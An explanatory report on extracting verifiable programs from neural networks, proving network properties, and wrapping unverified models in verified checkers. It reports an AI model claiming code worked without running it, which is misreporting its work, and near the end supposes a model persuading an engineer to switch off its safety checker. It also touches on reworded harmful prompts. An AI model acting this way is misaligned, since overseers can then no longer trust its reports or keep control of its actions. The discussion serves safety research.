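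## What code has been extracted from networks, and must it match them?

Researchers have extracted working programs from small neural networks, and in a few cases have also verified the programs. Whether the extracted program has to match the network depends on whether people then use the program or the network.

### MIPS

Michaud and colleagues, who include Tegmark, named their extraction system MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It dates from early 2024 and works on recurrent networks, which update a memory h after each input x and compute an output y from it:

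new h = f(old h, x)

y = g(new h)

Here f and g are themselves small networks. MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly, because a small network is easier to turn into code. A memory of two numbers was enough for binary addition.

The trained weights still look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, making one of f's memory values twice as large and halving every weight that multiplies it leaves the outputs the same. MIPS uses this freedom to turn many weights into zeros and ones. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

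Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers or bits in the memory. Suppose a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. These values differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write each value as 0.2 + 1.5k and store only k, which is 1, 2, 4 or 5. If the memory states form four clusters, as they did for the adder, two bits can represent them. There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the clusters, and MIPS keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

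MIPS then looks for a formula that fits each look-up table. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then every formula of up to six symbols. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when the researchers asked it to work out the rule from examples and write the program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, including finding the largest number so far in a sequence. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only ten inputs with their outputs on each of its three attempts, while each network trained on millions of examples. It is also weak evidence of how MIPS would compare with today's much stronger language models.

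Some extractions failed because the memory was too noisy. A few wrong entries in a look-up table are enough to keep any short formula from fitting it. Others failed because the network seemed to store continuous quantities, for example when it had to find the most common number in a list. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although its networks had learned all six.

The successful programs were sometimes strange, which suggests that some of a network's messiness can survive extraction even on very simple tasks. To compute a running total, one program starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the result. This is correct, but proving it requires the invariant that the variable plus the total so far equals 884. For a task that Python can express as "c and d", MIPS produced a formula with six cases and two memory variables.

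The researchers verified only the binary adder, with the Dafny proof that Tegmark described in his talk. They translated the program and wrote the invariants by hand. Their proof covers numbers of exactly ten digits, so there are only about a million pairs to add. They could have verified the original network directly by running it on every pair. Code has a real advantage only when the proof covers numbers of any length, as the loop proof in the previous section does.

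MIPS handles only recurrent networks, whereas the 2026 method in *Weights to Code* extracts Python from specially designed transformers.

### VIPER

VIPER, an older system, is a clearer example of verifying what was extracted. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes how it turns a network that plays a game or controls a machine into a decision tree, which is a program made of nested if-statements. Each if-statement compares an input with a fixed threshold, and each path through the tree ends in an action.

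VIPER first lets the network play, records what it does in each state, and fits a tree to these examples. Then the tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. Small mistakes lead the tree into states that the network would have avoided, so the tree needs examples of how to recover. VIPER repeats the process many times and keeps the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more points. Suppose the network estimates that the best action in one state will earn 10 points and the worst 9.9, so the choice matters by only 0.1. If the worst action in another state would lose all 10 points, VIPER picks that state 100 times as often when it fits the tree. This weighting kept the trees small. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while a similar method without the weighting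 needed 7,967.

Trees are easy to verify because each comparison limits a single input, so each path covers a box of inputs. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 paths, so 385 boxes cover every possible input. The tree chooses the same action throughout each box. To find how far a state can change before the action changes, a program only has to find the nearest box with a different action. It doesn't need to approximate anything or split the problem into further cases.

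| Task | What Bastani and colleagues proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | How much each of five states can change without changing the action | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 seconds |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | The pole stays up for ten time steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Balancing the pole in one place | The system settles from any state close to the target | 3.9 seconds |

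For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a neural network for the same five Pong states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. But network verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so these times no longer show how large the advantage is.

The trees also took few inputs. The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, although the network it learned from played from images. A tree that compared one pixel at a time with a threshold would probably need to be enormous. The two pole proofs used approximate equations for how the cart and pole move.

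In the simplified Pong proof, the researchers wanted to show that whenever the ball falls from the upper half of the screen, it is on its way up again within 40 steps. It would then follow by induction that the paddle never misses. The tree had only 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

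The original network did not make this mistake, so extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree that caused the problem and added one node that chose a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Such a repair would be harder in a network, because changing a weight usually affects the network's behaviour on many other inputs. Bastani and colleagues also point out that the network might have other counterexamples, which they could not rule out.

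Extraction can also copy a network's faults. The network that balanced the pole kept it from falling but didn't make it settle, and the tree extracted from that network had the same fault. To get a tree they could prove stable, the researchers had to extract it from a conventional controller instead.

A tree can be easy for a computer to verify but hard for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't trace for themselves why VIPER's deeper trees choose an action. Code distillation can therefore produce a verified program without explaining what the network learned.

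### Replacing a network and explaining it

If a program replaces a network, only the program needs a proof. The repaired Pong tree no longer does exactly what the network did, but this doesn't affect the proof that the tree never loses. A mismatch may still lower performance. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

However, a mismatch between the program and the network can affect safety as well as performance if the specification omits something that matters for safety. Suppose a network trained to drive a delivery robot also slows down near children. If the specification requires only that the robot never hits a wall, a program that doesn't slow down near children can still meet it. Developers who trust the network after years of testing would need evidence that the program behaves the same way before extending that trust to it.

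People can also extract a program in order to explain a network that they plan to keep using. They might prefer the network because it performs better, and hope that a proof about the program will show that the network is safe. For that, they need to prove how closely the two match. If P is the program, N the network and δ the largest allowed difference, they need

|N(x) − P(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in the domain.

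For example, if the program's output is never more than 0.5 and the network's output never differs from it by more than δ = 0.1, the network's output is never more than 0.6. But proving the bound δ requires verifying the trained network directly. This can be harder than proving the 0.6 limit without the program, because the network has to stay close to the program on every input, including those where its output is far below 0.6.

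Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved by MIPS if the extracted program always gave the right answers. They did not prove that the program and the network agree on every input. Correct answers are enough if the program is meant to replace the network, but not if it is meant to explain it.

The aircraft taxiing problems at VNN-COMP do include proofs of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues, researchers had approximated the network controller with linear formulas, each covering its own region of inputs. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a margin of the formula for that region. Nine tools proved this for every property, but each property involved only four inputs.

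### Checking that two networks match

Developers face a similar problem when they compress a network, for instance by removing weights, and want to know whether it still behaves the same. Proving that it does is called equivalence checking. A verifier can feed the same input to the original and compressed networks, subtract one output from the other, and bound the difference.

Bounding each network separately gives poor results. Take the two-neuron network from earlier,

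f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

with x between −1 and 1, and suppose somebody changes the weight 2 to 1.9. Interval bounds put the original output between −1 and 1 and the new one between −0.95 and 1. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2. But if the verifier subtracts the formulas first, ReLU(x) cancels and only 0.1·ReLU(x − 0.5) remains, which is never more than 0.05.

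This approach, called differential verification, also works in deeper networks. It tracks the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other network. If the numbers entering two ReLUs differ by 0.05, the numbers leaving them differ by at most 0.05. But the method requires the two networks to have matching neurons. The if-statements in an extracted program usually have no counterparts in the network, so a verifier can't compare the program with the network this way.

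Two image classifiers that differ even slightly will usually disagree about some images near the boundary between two labels, so defining a match as the same label for every input is too strict. One alternative is to require agreement only where the first classifier's top score is well above its other scores.

At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties of paired ACAS Xu networks. The properties were written in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format of Roy and colleagues and come from a set called "isomorphic ACAS Xu". The name suggests that the paired networks have the same layout, but the organisers had not yet received a description of the set when they published their report, so it is unclear how the networks differ or how closely they have to match. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so the results show little about larger networks.

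Even when a program always returns 0, proving that a network matches it can be as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

Developers can sometimes avoid comparing the extracted code with the network by proving that each extraction step preserves the network's behaviour. CompCert's proof works this way for compiled programs, and Relusplitter's rewritten networks also match the originals by construction.

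Only some of MIPS's steps are guaranteed to preserve the network's outputs. Rescaling the memory changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but rounding the weights or replacing a cluster of memory states with bits could change an output. To prove that the code matches the network, someone would have to show that the states never stray far enough from their clusters to change an output. This was easy to show for the hand-made adding network, but a trained network may not correct its errors so neatly.

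### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also help people verify the network without turning it into a program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no other layers of neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92% across the 16.8 million possible lists.

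The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on this accuracy with as little computation as possible. Such a limit differs from the properties described so far because it covers every possible input but allows some wrong answers. It doesn't identify the lists that the transformer gets wrong, so an attacker might still find them.

The simplest proof consists of running the transformer on every list. The shorter proofs rely on what the researchers had learned about how the transformer works. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 40, 37, 37, 37, the 40 gets about 93% of the weight.

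One of the shorter proofs is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It relies on the transformer's parts contributing separately to the output and on the order of the numbers hardly mattering. This means it only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the list 12, 50, 31, 7, it checks lists made from 50, 7 and 12 and lists made from 50, 7 and 31, and allows for the worst order.

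A still shorter proof, called sub-cubic, also uses the explanation of the attention weights. It replaces most of the detail in the attention scores with the rule that larger numbers score higher, and allows for whatever the rule leaves out. The last column of the table estimates how much the work would grow for lists of eight numbers, based on the researchers' formulas for the work required.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Growth in cost for eight numbers |
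|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2^47, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 34 million times |
| Cubic | 2^25, or about 34 million | 95.3% | 4 times |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21, or about 2 million | 70.2% | 2 times |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every list, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. A developer who needs to prove 99% accuracy can't use either proof.

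Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the transformer, and there was some evidence that a more accurate understanding made it possible to prove a higher minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats these proofs as a way to judge explanations. An explanation that leads to a short proof, with a proven minimum close to the real accuracy, is probably both simple and accurate.

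The same networks became much easier to verify once researchers understood their parts, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that messiness is an obstacle. But the researchers didn't have to replace the networks with code.

The main difficulty was the part of the transformer that nobody could explain. It looked like small random noise, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the noise pushes towards the wrong answer. If 100 parts each add an error of up to 0.1, the total could reach 10, although independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key challenge for the method. In a network with many layers, errors from one layer can also grow in the next.

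Replacing the network with a program avoids this problem because the program can leave out the noise. For this task, the program could be a single call to Python's max function, which is always right. But for a skill such as translation, nobody can be sure that what looks like noise isn't part of the skill.

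## What would change if verifiers reached frontier scale?

The largest deployed language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the version of GPT-2 that researchers tried to verify in 2026. A verifier that worked at that scale might prove local robustness, properties that hold over a broad input domain (such as every prompt up to a given length), or a relation between the model and something else, such as an extracted program. Nobody has proved any of these for a model that large, so we can only reason about how each would affect the case for extracting code, though there is some evidence about how verifiers might reach that scale.

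### Local robustness for a trillion parameters

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and it refuses. A verifier then proves that the chatbot still refuses when each number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to 0.001. The same person could ask, "My neighbour forgot her password and wants me to read her messages. What should I try?" This prompt has different words and more tokens, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the chatbot may well answer.

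If a change of 0.001 is as small for this model as it was for GPT-2, the proof's domain contains only one real prompt, and the developer already knew the reply to it from running the model once. More proofs of the same kind wouldn't help much, because people can word a request in far more ways than anyone could list.

Local proofs would be more useful for images. Many large models accept images, and changing each colour value by 1/255 gives another real image. An attacker might add faint noise to an image to make the model ignore its instructions. If a verifier proves that the model would give the same reply to every image close to the one it received, faint noise can't have caused that reply. But nobody can list users' images in advance, so the verifier would have to run each time a user submitted one.

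Local proofs at frontier scale would remove the objection that networks are too large, at least for local properties. They would also weaken the objection that networks are too messy, because the verifier would have succeeded without anyone understanding the model. However, Tegmark and Omohundro want people to be able to ensure that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. These requirements cover every input, so developers would still have reason to want a program they can verify for all inputs.

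### Proofs about every prompt

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a verifier could cover them all. Suppose also that a model's hidden instructions contain a password that the model needs to log in to a service but must not reveal. The obvious property to verify is that no prompt makes the model output the password. The verifier would probably find a counterexample quickly, because a user who already knows the password can ask the model to repeat it.

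A better property compares two copies of the model whose instructions differ only in the password, and requires both to give the same reply to every prompt. If the replies never depend on the password, they can't reveal it. Security researchers call this property noninterference, and it can be stated without defining harm. Many other requirements, such as never helping with fraud, can't be stated so simply.

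A verifier can only prove properties that are true, and many of the properties people want are probably false of today's models. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a paper which argues that a model remains open to adversarial prompts if training reduces an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it. A verifier that covered every prompt would therefore at first mainly find such prompts. Developers could retrain the model on each counterexample, but the model might then fail on a different prompt. Code would have an advantage even if verifiers were perfect, because a program's author can choose a design that makes the property true, for example by keeping a password in a part of the program that has no influence on replies.

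Still, proofs about every prompt would remove most of the practical reasons to extract code. Neither the network's size nor its messiness would be an obstacle, and a verifier that doesn't divide the network into meaningful parts would work even if it had none. Developers could keep all of the network's abilities instead of risking the loss of some through extraction. Proofs about programs would still have the advantage of covering prompts of any length by induction.

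The compute needed to check the proofs would depend on how many cases they contain. If checking one case takes about as much arithmetic as running the model once, checking a proof with a million cases would take about as much as a million runs. A company that answers millions of requests a day could do that, but nobody would have enough compute to check 10^15 cases.

A developer would also need more than the verifier's proof. In a talk about verifying AI agents, Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, said that combining network verifiers with other reasoning tools had made them harder to use in practice than researchers expected. The talk's slides, which the Topos Institute published, divide the work into three proofs:

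- The network has a certain property, stated in terms of its input and output numbers.
- That property implies something about the actual problem, such as distances and speeds.
- This in turn makes the whole system safe in its environment.

A faster verifier would help only with proving properties of the network's own inputs and outputs. For the email request, somebody would still have to show that a condition on embeddings and token scores means "the chatbot refuses to help with break-ins". Researchers could describe a broad set of rewordings by attaching a second network that generates them, as they did for the taxiing aircraft's camera images, but people would then have to judge whether that network leaves out any important ones.

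### Comparing the model with a program or an earlier version

A developer who updates a chatbot might want to prove that the new version refuses every prompt the old one refuses. The developer wouldn't have to define a harmful request, because the old version's behaviour serves as the definition. But if the old version answered the reworded email request, the new one may answer it too. A model that refuses everything would also pass, so the developer would need a second property that requires the new version to answer harmless prompts.

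This kind of proof will probably come sooner for an earlier version of the model than for an extracted program, because the program usually has nothing that corresponds to the model's neurons.

If a verifier could prove that a model's output always stays close to a program's, a proof about the program could serve as a step in a proof about the model, and the developer could keep running the model. The program's division into parts would then help people verify the network.

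Such comparisons would also make it safer to deploy the code. A proof that an extracted program matches its source network on every input would show that extraction had kept every important behavior, such as a delivery robot slowing down near children. A counterexample would identify an input on which the two differ. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that replacing a network with code loses no performance would therefore become much easier to test. Developers could then choose between a verified program and the matching model based on speed and cost.

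All this depends on how many inputs the comparison covers. A proof that a program and a model agree on one prompt and slight variations of it wouldn't show that either can replace the other.

### What verification researchers expect

Researchers who build verifiers write cautiously about scale. Daggitt said the past decade's progress covered fairly simple, linear specifications of "small-to-medium-sized neural networks". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, whose authors include several organisers of VNN-COMP, argues that the field has prioritised algorithms and tools and neglected the languages needed to state properties and connect proofs. Ladner and colleagues call network verification an open problem. Their ideas for future competitions include tracking progress from year to year and testing soundness more rigorously, but they set no target for language models.

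### Spreading the work over many GPUs

Some of the obstacles are engineering problems. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, GPU memory is the practical limit on verification, because standard tools use a single GPU to store all the weights and all the numbers that describe the bounds. The paper takes two methods used to train large models and adapts them to α,β-CROWN. The first divides each large matrix among several GPUs. The second has each GPU store a share of the weights and fetch the rest when it needs them.

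At four bytes each, a trillion weights take up 4 terabytes, about 170 times the memory of the GPU that most tools used at VNN-COMP 2026, so a single GPU isn't enough. The bounds a verifier computes can take up even more memory. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model represents each by 10,000 numbers, every layer has 10 million values. Expressing each of these as a linear function of all 10 million input numbers takes 10^14 coefficients, or 100 for every weight in the model. A verifier can compute the coefficients in batches instead of storing them all, but this takes longer.

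More memory doesn't make the bounds tighter. GPT-2 fits easily on one GPU, but layer-by-layer bounds were already too loose by its second layer.

### Splitting the network into parts

Another approach is to prove properties of parts of a network and combine the results, as people do with programs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) explains the assume-guarantee rule for two components. If one component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the other guarantees A, the whole system has property P. In a large network, the earlier layers could be the component that guarantees A and the later layers the one that relies on it, so the verifier would never need to load the whole network at once.

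The result depends heavily on the assumption. Take the two-neuron network again,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x from −1 to 1. The earlier part computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the later part computes h₁ − 2h₂. If the assumption gives only a separate range for each neuron, so that h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, the verifier can prove only that f ≤ 1. Suppose the assumption is instead

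h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ h₁ − 0.5

The earlier part guarantees this for every x, because lowering a ReLU's input by 0.5 lowers its output by at most 0.5. The later part can then use the fact that h₁ is at most h₂ + 0.5, which gives

h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.5 − h₂ ≤ 0.5

This proves the best possible limit without splitting into cases, and the proof about the later part doesn't mention x. The assumption works like a function's contract.

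The 2018 paper calls finding such an assumption the main challenge of the method, though it also mentions techniques that build assumptions automatically, by learning them or refining them step by step. A program's design often suggests what to assume. According to Daggitt's slides, people can't realistically prove a network's properties in an interactive theorem prover (a tool such as Lean, in which a person guides the proof) because networks are massive and have no parts with a clear meaning. So at least one verification researcher shares the concern behind Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest argument for code.

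Hai Duong and other developers of NeuralSAT have since applied the assume-guarantee rule to networks themselves, in *Compositional neural network verification via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Ladner and colleagues cite. The rule would help networks most in the comparison with code if the assumptions between layers turned out to be short, because a large network would then have parts with simple contracts, even though nobody had designed them. If each assumption needed millions of inequalities, splitting the network would save memory, but the proof would be about as hard to find as before.

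### Networks built to be verified

Developers can also choose a type of network that is easier to verify, such as the two-level lattice networks in TLLVerifyBench. These networks compute several linear functions, take the smallest value in each of several groups, and output the largest of those results. To prove that the output never exceeds 10, a verifier has to show that the functions in each group can't all exceed 10 at once, which takes one linear program per group. The largest networks in the competition have 64 groups, so 64 linear programs are enough, and the number of cases doesn't double with each neuron.

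Nobody has shown that a network of this type can do what a language model does, and doing so might take an enormous number of groups. The competition used randomly generated networks, which don't test this.

Binary networks, which use only the weights +1 and −1, avoid most rounding problems if their inputs are whole numbers, because all their sums are then whole numbers too. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan contributed three such networks to VNN-COMP, all of which recognise traffic signs. The one with no ordinary weights labelled 81.5% of German signs correctly, while the most accurate one, which also has about 2,400 ordinary weights, reached 96.5%. The most accurate network also received larger images, so the ordinary weights may not explain the whole difference.

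These methods require the developer to replace the existing model, as do code distillation and training an ordinary network to be easier to verify. They may even converge with code distillation, because a network with whole-number states, separate variables and a known contract for each part would have most of the features that make a program easy to verify.

### Verifiers written by AI

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Opus 4.8 to write most of Vibecheck, a verifier that took second place at VNN-COMP 2026. They call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means that people describe what they want and let an AI write the code.

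| Tool | Place | Points | Instances settled, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489 | 1,378 |

nnenum is an older tool from the same university group, though it ran without a GPU and entered only about half as many problem sets as Vibecheck. The result is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the work of building a competitive verifier. It is weaker evidence that AI can build one that goes beyond the existing tools. Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and adjustable lines for each ReLU, although its developers say that its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs may be new. On 60 properties that Kaulen selected to include many difficult ones, it settled 33, while α,β-CROWN settled 38.

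Claude also had direction from an expert, Bak, who has built network verifiers for years and has co-written reports on the competition since 2021. The competition supplies thousands of problems from earlier years, so developers can compare a new tool's answers with those of other verifiers. Nobody has a similar collection of answers for a trillion-parameter model, which would make it harder for an AI to check whether its verifier worked.

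An AI's own assurance can't replace such checks. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a lecture at the University of Tartu, Vojdani (2026) showed an exchange about a program he had asked Opus 4.8 to write and validate. When the program's demonstration gave unexpected output, the model wrote that it had claimed the code worked without running it. Vojdani also described systems in which a language model proposes code, specifications and invariants. When a separate tool checks a proposed invariant, a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

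An AI could help verify networks in the same way. It might propose an assumption between two layers, such as the inequality h₂ ≥ h₁ − 0.5, for a verifier to check. It could also propose a region of safe states for a controller, or suggest which neuron to split next. Tegmark expects the success rates for verified programs to improve greatly soon. If they do, that progress may well make proofs about networks easier to find too, so better AI isn't by itself a reason to prefer extracting code.

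AI may, however, speed up proofs about programs more than proofs about networks. When a proof about a program fails, an AI can rewrite the program with simpler loops or whole numbers and try again. It can't change a network this freely without retraining it and risking some of its abilities. Language models have also learned from large libraries of human-written proofs about programs, but little comparable material exists for networks. Nobody has measured the difference in progress. One test would be to give the same AI a network and a program that do the same job, and compare how much computation it needs to prove the same property of each.

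### A verified check around an unverified model

Developers may not need to verify the model if they can verify a small component that checks each action before it happens. Suppose a model drives the car from the earlier stopping-distance example, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s, and the model proposes keeping that speed for another second.

- If the wall is 70 metres away, the car will have 50 metres left after that second. This is enough to stop, so the checker allows the action.
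- If the wall is 50 metres away, the car will have only 30 metres left. The checker rejects the action and brakes, and the car stops 10 metres from the wall.

The checker takes a few lines of arithmetic. As long as it receives the correct distance and speed and the brakes work, the car never hits the wall, even if the model proposing the actions has a trillion parameters or is adversarial.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) provides a way to describe this arrangement. It writes the safety of a whole system as

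Φ(W(S(N)))

where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, W is the physical world and Φ is the safety requirement. The developer first chooses a specification ψ for the network. A network verifier then proves that N satisfies ψ, and a person uses a theorem prover to show that any network satisfying ψ makes the system safe. A language called Vehicle connects the two proofs. If S contains a checker that blocks every unsafe action, ψ can be empty, and nobody has to prove anything about the network.

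Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that an AI must prove its actions are safe works similarly. They would enforce it with "provable contracts", secure hardware that allows an action only after confirming that it meets a formal specification. They want these contracts on DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chip factories, so that a terrorist who used AI to design and release a virus would have to get past a separate check at each stage.

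The middle course needs a verified checker, but the checker doesn't have to reproduce any of the model's abilities, so an engineer can write it from a specification without extracting anything from the model. The checker also needs reliable information, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably accurate sensors among the unsolved problems.

Some checks will need a network as well. If the car uses a camera to measure its distance from the wall, a network has to estimate that distance from the image, and a wrong estimate could cause a crash. A chatbot might need a network to recognise dangerous requests. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers like those in safeNLP could screen inputs before they reach a more complex model. Such classifiers can be small, so the most useful advance would be proofs that cover all the ways people might word a request. A verifier that scaled to a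 trillion parameters but covered only tiny changes to each prompt would add little.

A checker can miss harm that results from several permitted actions. Someone could order a dangerous DNA sequence in short pieces from different companies, and each piece might pass on its own. To prevent this, the checkers would have to share records of earlier orders, and the specification would have to cover combinations of orders.

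Checking a model's words is harder still. A checker can limit whom a model may email, but nobody has a formal specification that separates honest persuasion from manipulation. If a model persuades an engineer to switch the checker off, the proof that the checker works no longer protects anyone.
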